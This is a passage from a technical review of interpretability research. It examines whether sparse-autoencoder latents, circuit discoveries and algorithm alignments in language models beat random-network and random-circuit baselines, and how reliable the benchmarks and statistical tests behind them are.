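where pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in the texts that activate it most. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. With base-2 logarithms, one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomized networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. But entropy is not a measure of meaning either, since the latents of the noise control had consistently high entropy and were almost impossible to describe.

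### A toy model of superposition

Heap and colleagues used a toy model to explain how a random network could contain sparse structure for an SAE to find. They generated a list z of feature activations, most of them small and a few large, and compressed it into fewer dimensions:

x = Dz + ε,

where the columns of D are the feature directions and ε is a little noise. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

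Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

This has the same form as before, with the same sparse z, but the directions are now the columns of WD rather than those of D. An SAE can search for them in the same way.

The tokens of a text fit this model exactly. If z has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others, and D is the embedding table, then Dz is the current token's embedding. Because z has only one nonzero entry, it is sparse even when the embedding table is random. The network's skip connections carry the embedding to later layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "nature" from a random network because the word recurs in the text. The noise control prevents this, because "nature" gets a different embedding each time it appears.

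Multiplication by a matrix preserves sparse structure, but networks also contain non-linear functions. Heap and colleagues passed data made from three features in two dimensions through a small random network with ReLU. Both the inputs and the outputs formed three arms, one per feature, but the outputs had fewer points between the arms, so the random network seemed to have sharpened the structure.

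A larger test compared superposed data with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. At equal explained variance, SAEs represented the superposed inputs much more sparsely than the noise. The difference nearly disappeared after both passed through a random network, which suggests that random layers produce sparse activations whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

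Heap and colleagues did not settle whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add their own. Preservation seems to matter more for the interpretability scores. The noise control sent unstructured embeddings through many layers, and any sparsity those layers added did not produce latents that a language model could describe. This evidence is indirect because the layers in that control were trained rather than random.

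### Cases where the random network did worse

Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier run the same kind of control and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained one SAE on a single-layer language model and another on a version of the model with random weights. Heap and colleagues note that the interpretability scores differed clearly between the two, which they consider consistent with their own results, where the gap was largest for small models.

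A forum thread about the paper by Heap and colleagues, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, quotes Bricken and colleagues on the latents they found in the random version. Many responded to single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. Both studies therefore found single-token latents in random networks, but the two studies' scoring methods favored such latents to different degrees.

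One commenter in the thread argued that single-token latents inflate the score because "active on this token" is the easiest description to write and to check. The commenter expected that an SAE on a random network would not contain latents more interesting than these, such as one that tracks position in the text. The general argument is reasonable, but the example is doubtful. Chi and colleagues showed that an untrained transformer's activations contain information about position because of its causal mask, so an SAE might well find it.

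The difference between trained and random models is clearer in chess. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen, Wright and others, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. The choice of score probably matters at least as much. The chess researchers could compare latents with known facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3. As in the board-game probing studies, the latest move alone is not enough to recover such facts, so latents that only identified that move would score badly. When a language model describes latents in ordinary text, a latent can get full credit for identifying a token.

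### SAEs with frozen random parts

The second control keeps the trained network and prevents part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent has a fixed random direction, and only the encoder and the constants can adapt.
- In the frozen encoder, the random weights that determine what activates each latent stay fixed. The SAE still learns the activation thresholds and the decoder.
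- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move during training, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

They trained these versions on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents per token. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

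| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, while guessing would score 0.5. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

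Korznikov and colleagues summarize these results by saying that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability, probing and causal editing, but this is true only if one picks the best baseline for each score. The soft-frozen decoder closely matches trained SAEs in interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder does so in probing. The two fully frozen versions explain far less variance than trained SAEs and are clearly worse at editing.

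The gap in causal editing is larger than it looks, because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the fully trained SAE gained 0.22, the SAE with a frozen encoder 0.14, and the one with a frozen decoder only 0.05. In the other two layers tested, every SAE, even the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. No version edited the model well in those layers, so the similar scores are little evidence about whether training helped.

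Korznikov and colleagues also ran statistical tests, in which the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Each comparison used three runs of each version, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

The probing result is the best evidence that a score can be high without learned directions. The frozen decoder has as many latents to search as the fully trained SAE (73,728), so its score shows how much of the probing score comes from the size of the search. For this layer, the size of the search accounts for most of the score above chance.

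### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

Korznikov and colleagues treat the soft-frozen decoder as nearly random because its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. They calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 directions being able to align fully with a given feature within that limit is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But partial alignment may be enough.

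Suppose a latent starts in a random direction d, and f is a feature direction at right angles to it. The latent can move to 0.8d + 0.6f without breaking the rule. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, whereas random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have similarities of about 0.02. Several latents together can get even closer to the feature. If four latents move towards f in this way and are active at the same time, their learned parts add up to 2.4f. Their random parts point in different directions, so their sum has a length of only about 1.6. The four latents' total has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the feature, although no single latent exceeds 0.6.

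The results fit this explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691 and the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. Fixing the directions, with the same kind of random start, gave 0.430 and 0.562, so this last step lowered both scores more than all the earlier tightening. On probing, however, the fixed directions scored slightly higher than the tightly limited ones (0.669 compared with 0.637).

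Korznikov and colleagues do have evidence that SAEs can do well without moving their directions far. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most directions were still close to where they had started, and 86% by the end. They infer that much of what looks like feature discovery may consist of small adjustments to random directions. But small adjustments to many directions can add up to a lot of learning, so the soft-frozen decoder is better seen as a restricted SAE than as a null model.

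### Why random directions can reconstruct activations

A frozen decoder with uniformly random directions still explains about 43% of the variance in layer 12 of Gemma. A rough calculation shows that reaching that figure requires almost no information about the activations.

Take an activation vector h of length 1 and suppose the encoder selects the 160 directions that point most nearly the same way as h. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, even these have an average cosine similarity with h of only about 0.07. Let S be the sum of their squared similarities, which is about 0.69. Weight each direction by its similarity and add them up. The part of the sum that points along h has length S. The rest consists of nearly unrelated vectors, so its squared length is also about S. With the best overall scaling, the sum explains

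S² / (S² + S) = S / (1 + S) ≈ 0.41

of the squared length of h. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.43 in layer 12 and 0.40 in layer 19. For Llama, which has more dimensions and a larger dictionary, the same calculation gives 0.30, and they measured 0.27.

The calculation works for any vector h, including random noise, so the baseline for an SAE of this size is an explained variance of roughly 0.4. The fully trained SAE's 0.85 should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero. The frozen decoder in the table did better, at 0.57, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which gave it some information about the trained network.

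### A test with 3,200 known features

To check directly whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data.

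When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent of the BatchTopK SAE. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

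Reconstruction of 67% is not strong for this dataset, although Korznikov and colleagues describe it as reasonably strong. By the calculation above, 20 directions chosen from 3,200 random ones would explain about 60% of the variance in 100 dimensions. The three SAEs that failed barely improved on that, so comparing their reconstruction scores with a random-dictionary baseline would have shown their failure.

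TopK's success shows that the information needed to find the features was present, so the other three SAEs failed at a solvable task. It is less clear how general the failure is. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a larger synthetic benchmark with related features, and TopK again did best. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with the same benchmark's recommended settings. Their latents matched true features with average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin's score is more lenient because it counts only matched pairs, but the earlier failures may also be partly due to the training settings.

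TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again performed nearly as well as the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was specific to the simplified data.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin examined the scores themselves, using SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. One check evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds. To be reliably different, two single evaluations had to differ by at least 0.016 on automated interpretability, 0.035 on probing with one latent, and 0.004 on causal editing. In the table, the probing scores of the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.029, which is below the threshold for probing, although each of those scores averages three runs.

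In another check, Chanin saved SAEs at many points during training and scored every copy. A useful score should generally rise as training continues. Two intervention scores in the collection fell over training when Chanin removed large numbers of latents, so taken literally, they would favour an SAE with less training. The first, spurious correlation removal, measures whether deleting latents can remove a bias from a classifier. The second, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether deleting the latents for one class leaves other classes alone.

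Chanin also tested the scores on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did much better and usually rose with SAE quality, but it distinguished poorly between good and very good SAEs. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every SAE reached 99% accuracy in detecting single features, regardless of how well its directions matched the true ones. A version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable score overall. Chanin could not test automated interpretability or causal editing on synthetic data because both need real language.

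Most of these scores are also too noisy for the comparisons researchers usually want to make. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. A ranking of similar SAEs based on one run may therefore mostly reflect the choice of seed.

Reconstruction can also improve while latents become less dependable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents in GPT-2 stay active when a text is paraphrased. When they raised the number of latents a TopK SAE may use at once from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Many rare latents were only just above the cutoff for selection, so a small change in wording was enough to drop them below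 it.

### Whether the same latents return

If a latent corresponds to something in the network, another SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAE's initialization. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose's figure is lower partly because they counted a match only when the encoder and decoder agreed on a one-to-one pairing.

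They then repeated the procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable. Automated interpretability did not reveal the problem, because latents from the random network could still score highly. Recurrence across seeds is therefore one of the few general SAE scores that clearly separated a trained language model from a random one.

This result is a little surprising, since the toy model implies that a random network contains real token directions for an SAE to find. One possible explanation is that there are too many for one SAE to learn. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so different runs may have learned different tokens or groups of tokens. Training larger dictionaries on the random network could test this.

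Recurrence should also distinguish Korznikov and colleagues' closest baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, from a fully trained SAE with many stable latents. If two latents from separate runs both move as far as the rule allows towards the same feature, they share only the learned part of their directions, so their cosine similarity is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues did not report this comparison.

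Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to fragments of words, but as a group they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run. In a synthetic test, 20 of 100 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time, so individual latents reappeared in only about 25% of runs. In such cases, the region is a more reliable finding than any latent in it.

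Measuring whether latents recur across SAEs requires a separate baseline, because even a random direction will resemble some latent by chance. With 16,384 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, its best match has a cosine similarity of about 0.14. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares the similarity between SAEs with the similarity between random dictionaries. When compute limited training, the similarity between SAEs could remain within 1.5% of the random value even though reconstruction appeared to have converged.

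Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap between reconstruction and recurrence. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents in BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma closely matched a reference latent. This share rose to 29% at 50 million tokens.

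A looser measure, which requires only that the encoder and decoder match the same latent in the reference, already gave 67% at 5 million tokens. That figure may be misleading, because if the SAEs shared a random starting point, latents that had barely moved would match anyway. The SAEs probably did share one, since the matched latents in two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which would otherwise be extremely unlikely.

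### SAEs or their metrics?

The random-network results are mostly evidence against the metrics. An SAE with a latent for the word "nature" describes a random network accurately, because the network's activations do identify that word. But an easily described latent is not evidence that the network learned something. Heap and colleagues draw the same distinction, and they do not claim that SAEs on trained networks find nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

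The results with frozen SAEs also cast doubt on some metrics, especially single-latent probing. But they do not show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones. Fully freezing the directions made reconstruction much worse and removed most of the ability to edit the model, and the version that came closest to trained SAEs could still learn. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

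The case against SAEs themselves rests on other evidence. Three of the four designs missed nearly all the features in a synthetic task that the fourth could solve. Chanin also cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. Better metrics would not change that result, because it measures performance on a practical task.

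Most of these scores are averages over many latents, so they can't show whether a claim about a particular latent is true. An SAE with a mediocre average may contain an excellent latent for legal text, and a high average may come from thousands of latents for single words. A researcher who reports a latent for legal text needs to compare it with the best such latent that the same search finds in random networks.

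## Circuits and algorithms compared with random alternatives

An SAE latent describes something a network represents, while a circuit claim describes how the network produces an output. To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains. A good result can mislead because many other circuits may pass the same test, and some methods can even match an algorithm to a network with random weights.

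### How researchers find and score a circuit

Researchers usually treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its feed-forward layers and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer). An edge connects two nodes when one node's output forms part of the other's input. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the model's input to its output.

A circuit cannot run by itself, because its nodes still need something in place of the inputs from missing edges. Zero ablation supplies zeros. Activation patching supplies activations from a corrupted prompt. In the greater-than task, for example, a language model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The researcher

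1. runs the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, and saves the activations;
2. runs it on the original sentence, but sends the saved activations along every edge outside the circuit; and
3. checks whether the model still prefers numbers above 73.

The edges outside the circuit now carry no information about the number 73, so any remaining preference must come from the circuit.

The search algorithm ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same operation to find circuits. It starts with the whole graph and patches one edge at a time. If patching an edge changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model's output less closely.

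Researchers then measure the circuit's faithfulness. The simplest measure is the average of |s(model) − s(circuit)| over many prompts, where s is a score for success on the task. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model completes sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to", and s is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is a raw output score before conversion to a probability. If s is 3.5 for the model and 3.3 for the circuit, the difference is 0.2.

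Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 0.2 for the IOI circuit they found in GPT-2 small. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that this number is hard to interpret without a reference point. A gap of 0.2 from the model's score is excellent if random circuits of the same size typically miss it by 3, but if they typically miss it by 0.3, almost any circuit of that size would have done about as well.

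### Three strict tests

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the researchers knew the correct circuit in advance. The IOI and greater-than circuits are both in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, in a two-layer toy transformer, continues repeated sequences, so that after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it predicts "ley". The docstring circuit, in a four-layer toy transformer, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

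The equivalence test checks whether the circuit does the task as well as the full model. For each example, the researchers record which of the two scores higher. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of examples, and the circuit fails the test if they reject this hypothesis.

The independence test checks whether the rest of the model can still do part of the task:

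1. On each example, compute the score of the full model and the score of the model with the circuit knocked out.
2. Measure the dependence between the two lists of scores with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects non-linear relations.
3. Shuffle one list and measure the dependence again, many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles that give a stronger dependence than the real pairing.

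A low p-value means that the remaining edges still carry information about how well the model performs, so the circuit fails the test. This formula leaves out the added 1, so the test gave the greater-than circuit a p-value of 0.000. With at least 19 shuffles, the corrected formula would give the same verdict.

The minimality test looks for edges that the circuit does not need. The difficulty is knowing how much the score changes when one removes an unnecessary edge, since the change is rarely exactly zero. Shi and colleagues estimate it from inflated circuits:

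1. Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average absolute change in the score.
2. Add a random path from input to output to the original circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change. Repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times.
3. Assume that the circuit's edge matters more than at least 90% of the random edges, and reject this with a binomial test if it beats too few of them.
4. Do the same for every edge, with a Bonferroni correction. If any edge is rejected, the circuit is not minimal.

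Suppose there are 1,000 random edges. An edge that matters more than 890 of them is kept, because 890 is only about one standard deviation below 900. An edge that matters more than just 850 of them counts as unnecessary, because 850 is more than five standard deviations below 900.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of examples the circuit wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
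| Two Tracr circuits | Pass (identical to the model) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues count the docstring circuit as minimal in the main text, but state in an appendix that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed the minimality test, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones. In GPT-2, they could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

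In all three tests, a circuit passes when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. A circuit that beats the model on 2 of 10 examples passes the equivalence test (p = 0.18), while one that beats it on 20 of 100 fails (p < 0.0001). Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit. The induction task had only 40 passages of text, so its circuit may have passed the independence test partly because the test had low statistical power.

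The tests can also be too strict. The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores far too high as often as far too low passes. The independence test can fail a complete circuit if the rest of the model is biased toward some names. A general bias toward "Mary" raises both the full model's score and the knocked-out model's score whenever Mary is the right answer, which makes the two scores dependent even if only the circuit computes who received the drink.

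### How good a random circuit is

Shi and colleagues also compared the four natural circuits with random ones, which they built by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size. To pass, a natural circuit had to be significantly more faithful than 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits at each size, that means beating at least 96.

All four passed against some larger random circuits. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat those with 90%. The 90% result is less remarkable than it sounds, because almost every random circuit of that size lacks an edge the task needs. For example, if a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it includes all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

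Random circuits of the same size as the candidate are an even weaker baseline, especially if their edges don't have to connect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models and compared each with 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of 80,581 edges, and a random set of that size contains any particular pair of edges less than 0.1% of the time. Most such sets can't pass information from the input to the output.

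Knocking circuits out gave less consistent results. Removing any of Shi and colleagues' four natural circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from elsewhere in the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere, including the circuit itself, the docstring circuit no longer stood out from the random sets. In the IOI and greater-than tasks, patching the candidate circuit did more damage than patching the entire model. Patching the entire model produces its answer to the corrupted prompt, whereas patching only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts and may leave other components pushing towards a wrong answer. With zero ablation, removing the circuit no longer did more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

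None of these comparisons accounts for the search that produced the circuit. A fairer null distribution would come from running the same search on null networks and recording the best circuit found in each, as with searches for the best layer or unit.

That comparison needs a different score, however. A randomized language model gives "Mary" and "John" similar logits on every prompt, so s is always near zero and even an empty circuit reproduces it. Dividing a circuit's error by the error of an empty circuit in the same network would show how much of the network's own variation the circuit accounts for.

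### Thousands of perfect explanations

A circuit can beat every random alternative and still not be the only good one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Starting from circuits, they listed every subnetwork, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to label each unit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They also started from algorithms, taking a formula for XOR and looking for units whose activations could represent its intermediate steps.

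The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or some 45,500 explanations in total. The second tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first search, and from 8 to 3,700 for the second.

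Many of these explanations differ very little. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations. In some of them, a second-layer unit receives "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". Some of these label the unit OR, and others say it copies its first input. The two labels disagree only when the first statement is false and the second is true, which never happens. Feeding the unit that combination directly would show which label is right.

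Other explanations are relabellings. Two of the four formulas that fitted this network were

(A or B) and not (A and B), and

not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

They use the same two units, with 0 and 1 swapped, so the raw counts exaggerate the disagreement. Some of it is real, though, because two different units in the first layer both represent "A or B", and an explanation can use either one.

A more complicated task did not remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, searched only its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Training a small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one.

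They also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Such a network does compute the gate, so these explanations are not false positives in the usual sense. But the result shows that training does not cause the multiple explanations, and that a perfect circuit is not by itself evidence of learning.

### Unstable circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether repeating a search returns the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant EAP-IG. EAP estimates each edge's effect without patching the edges one by one. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation between two prompts by the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to small changes in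 that activation. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the prompts. Both methods then average each edge's score over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges.

The researchers first measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small. An edge's effect varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore adds noise, but some of the variation comes from the network itself.

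They then reran the EAP-IG search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn at random from the original examples with replacement. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
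| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model make different predictions. The rows are not fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks, and errors on that task were often high.

The choice of method mattered even more. On the greater-than task in a version of Llama-3.2-1B, six of seven settings gave circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Two of these circuits, one with 28 edges and the other with 10, shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086).

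The high errors limit what these results show about good circuits. On IOI, the same model's circuits ranged from 3 to 12 edges, yet five of the seven had an error of exactly 0.69, as would happen if none of those five did better than an empty circuit. Makou and colleagues had a similar problem with EAP-IG. At the circuit sizes ACDC produced, it recovered only 2–15% of accuracy in the larger Pythia models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Some of the instability may therefore come from comparing circuits that barely work. Testing them against random circuits of the same size would show how many do no better than chance.

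Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More data or better estimates might make a circuit stable, but in their XOR networks several explanations fitted perfectly, and no amount of data would have narrowed them to one.

### Different circuits with the same effect

When two searches return different circuits, the network may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have found different parts of one. Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases with a copying task. The model receives five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and should then produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a mixed control condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models.

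The circuits looked specialized because those from the same band shared slightly more edges than those from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. But even circuits from the same band could differ a lot, with an average index of only 0.385 in the largest model. That average is still far above chance. Two random sets that each contain a fraction f of the edges have a Jaccard index of about f/(2 − f), which is 0.014 for circuits of this size.

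To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. On average, the added edges helped the other conditions 81–97% as much as they helped their own band. Edges that did something specific to rare words should have helped with rare words most. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of separate computations.

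A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect real specialization, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same analysis found different circuits and different functions.

The evidence supports a shared mechanism for copying, but it does not show that the individual circuits are completely interchangeable. First, the extra edges helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but the larger models then performed so badly that there was little accuracy left to compare. Second, in the largest model, circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare words, while circuits from rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words.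 The paper attributes this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger, which is plausible because the pattern did not recur on a second task.

The study also exposes a flaw in many circuit evaluations, which keep every outgoing edge of any node that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would also inflate the scores of random circuits, because the circuit being tested would be close to the whole model. For example, if a node has 100 outgoing edges and a random circuit keeps 2.8% of all edges, there is a 94% chance that it keeps at least one of that node's edges, and the evaluation then restores the rest.

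### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. They test the match with interchange interventions, which copy some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

Suppose a network receives four items and answers "yes" if the left pair and the right pair both match or if neither does. A proposed algorithm works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the results. For the input A, A, B, C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, the left pair does not match. If the researcher copies the algorithm's result for the left pair from the second input into the first, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching, and its answer changes to "yes". The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks its output.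 Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The variable can be spread across many units. In distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, the researcher trains an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, on a layer's activations h. Some coordinates of φ(h) stand for the variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and lets the network continue. Usually φ is a rotation or a similar linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, also allows nonlinear maps.

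### Matching an algorithm to a random network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
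4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof works because φ is almost unconstrained. Since activations identify the input, φ can put the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and encode the input in the others. Replacing the variable's value with a different one then creates a combination that never occurs normally, and φ⁻¹ is free to map this combination to an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. φ⁻¹ has no such freedom when the replacement leaves the variable unchanged, so the network's own answer must already be right. This is why the proof needs the fifth assumption.

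The theorem therefore does not cover a random network, which can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks, using reversible neural networks as flexible alignment maps. On the matching-pairs task, the best of five runs aligned a randomly initialized three-layer network to the algorithm with an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The result for language models was stronger. The proposed algorithm for IOI has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and uses it to choose the other name. The researchers trained the maps on a million swaps. Randomly initialized Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters all reached an IIA of almost 100%, although none could do the task. In the largest of these models, a flexible enough map gave near-perfect scores at every stage of training, so the researchers could not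 tell from the score when the model had learned IOI.

A low IIA can reflect a failure to train φ even when a suitable map exists. For one algorithm for the matching-pairs task, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map in the main experiments, although the network had learned the task and further tests suggested that the necessary information was present.

### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise if φ has to be linear. The reason is clearest when φ is a rotation. Swapping coordinates then changes the activation h to

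h + P(h′ − h),

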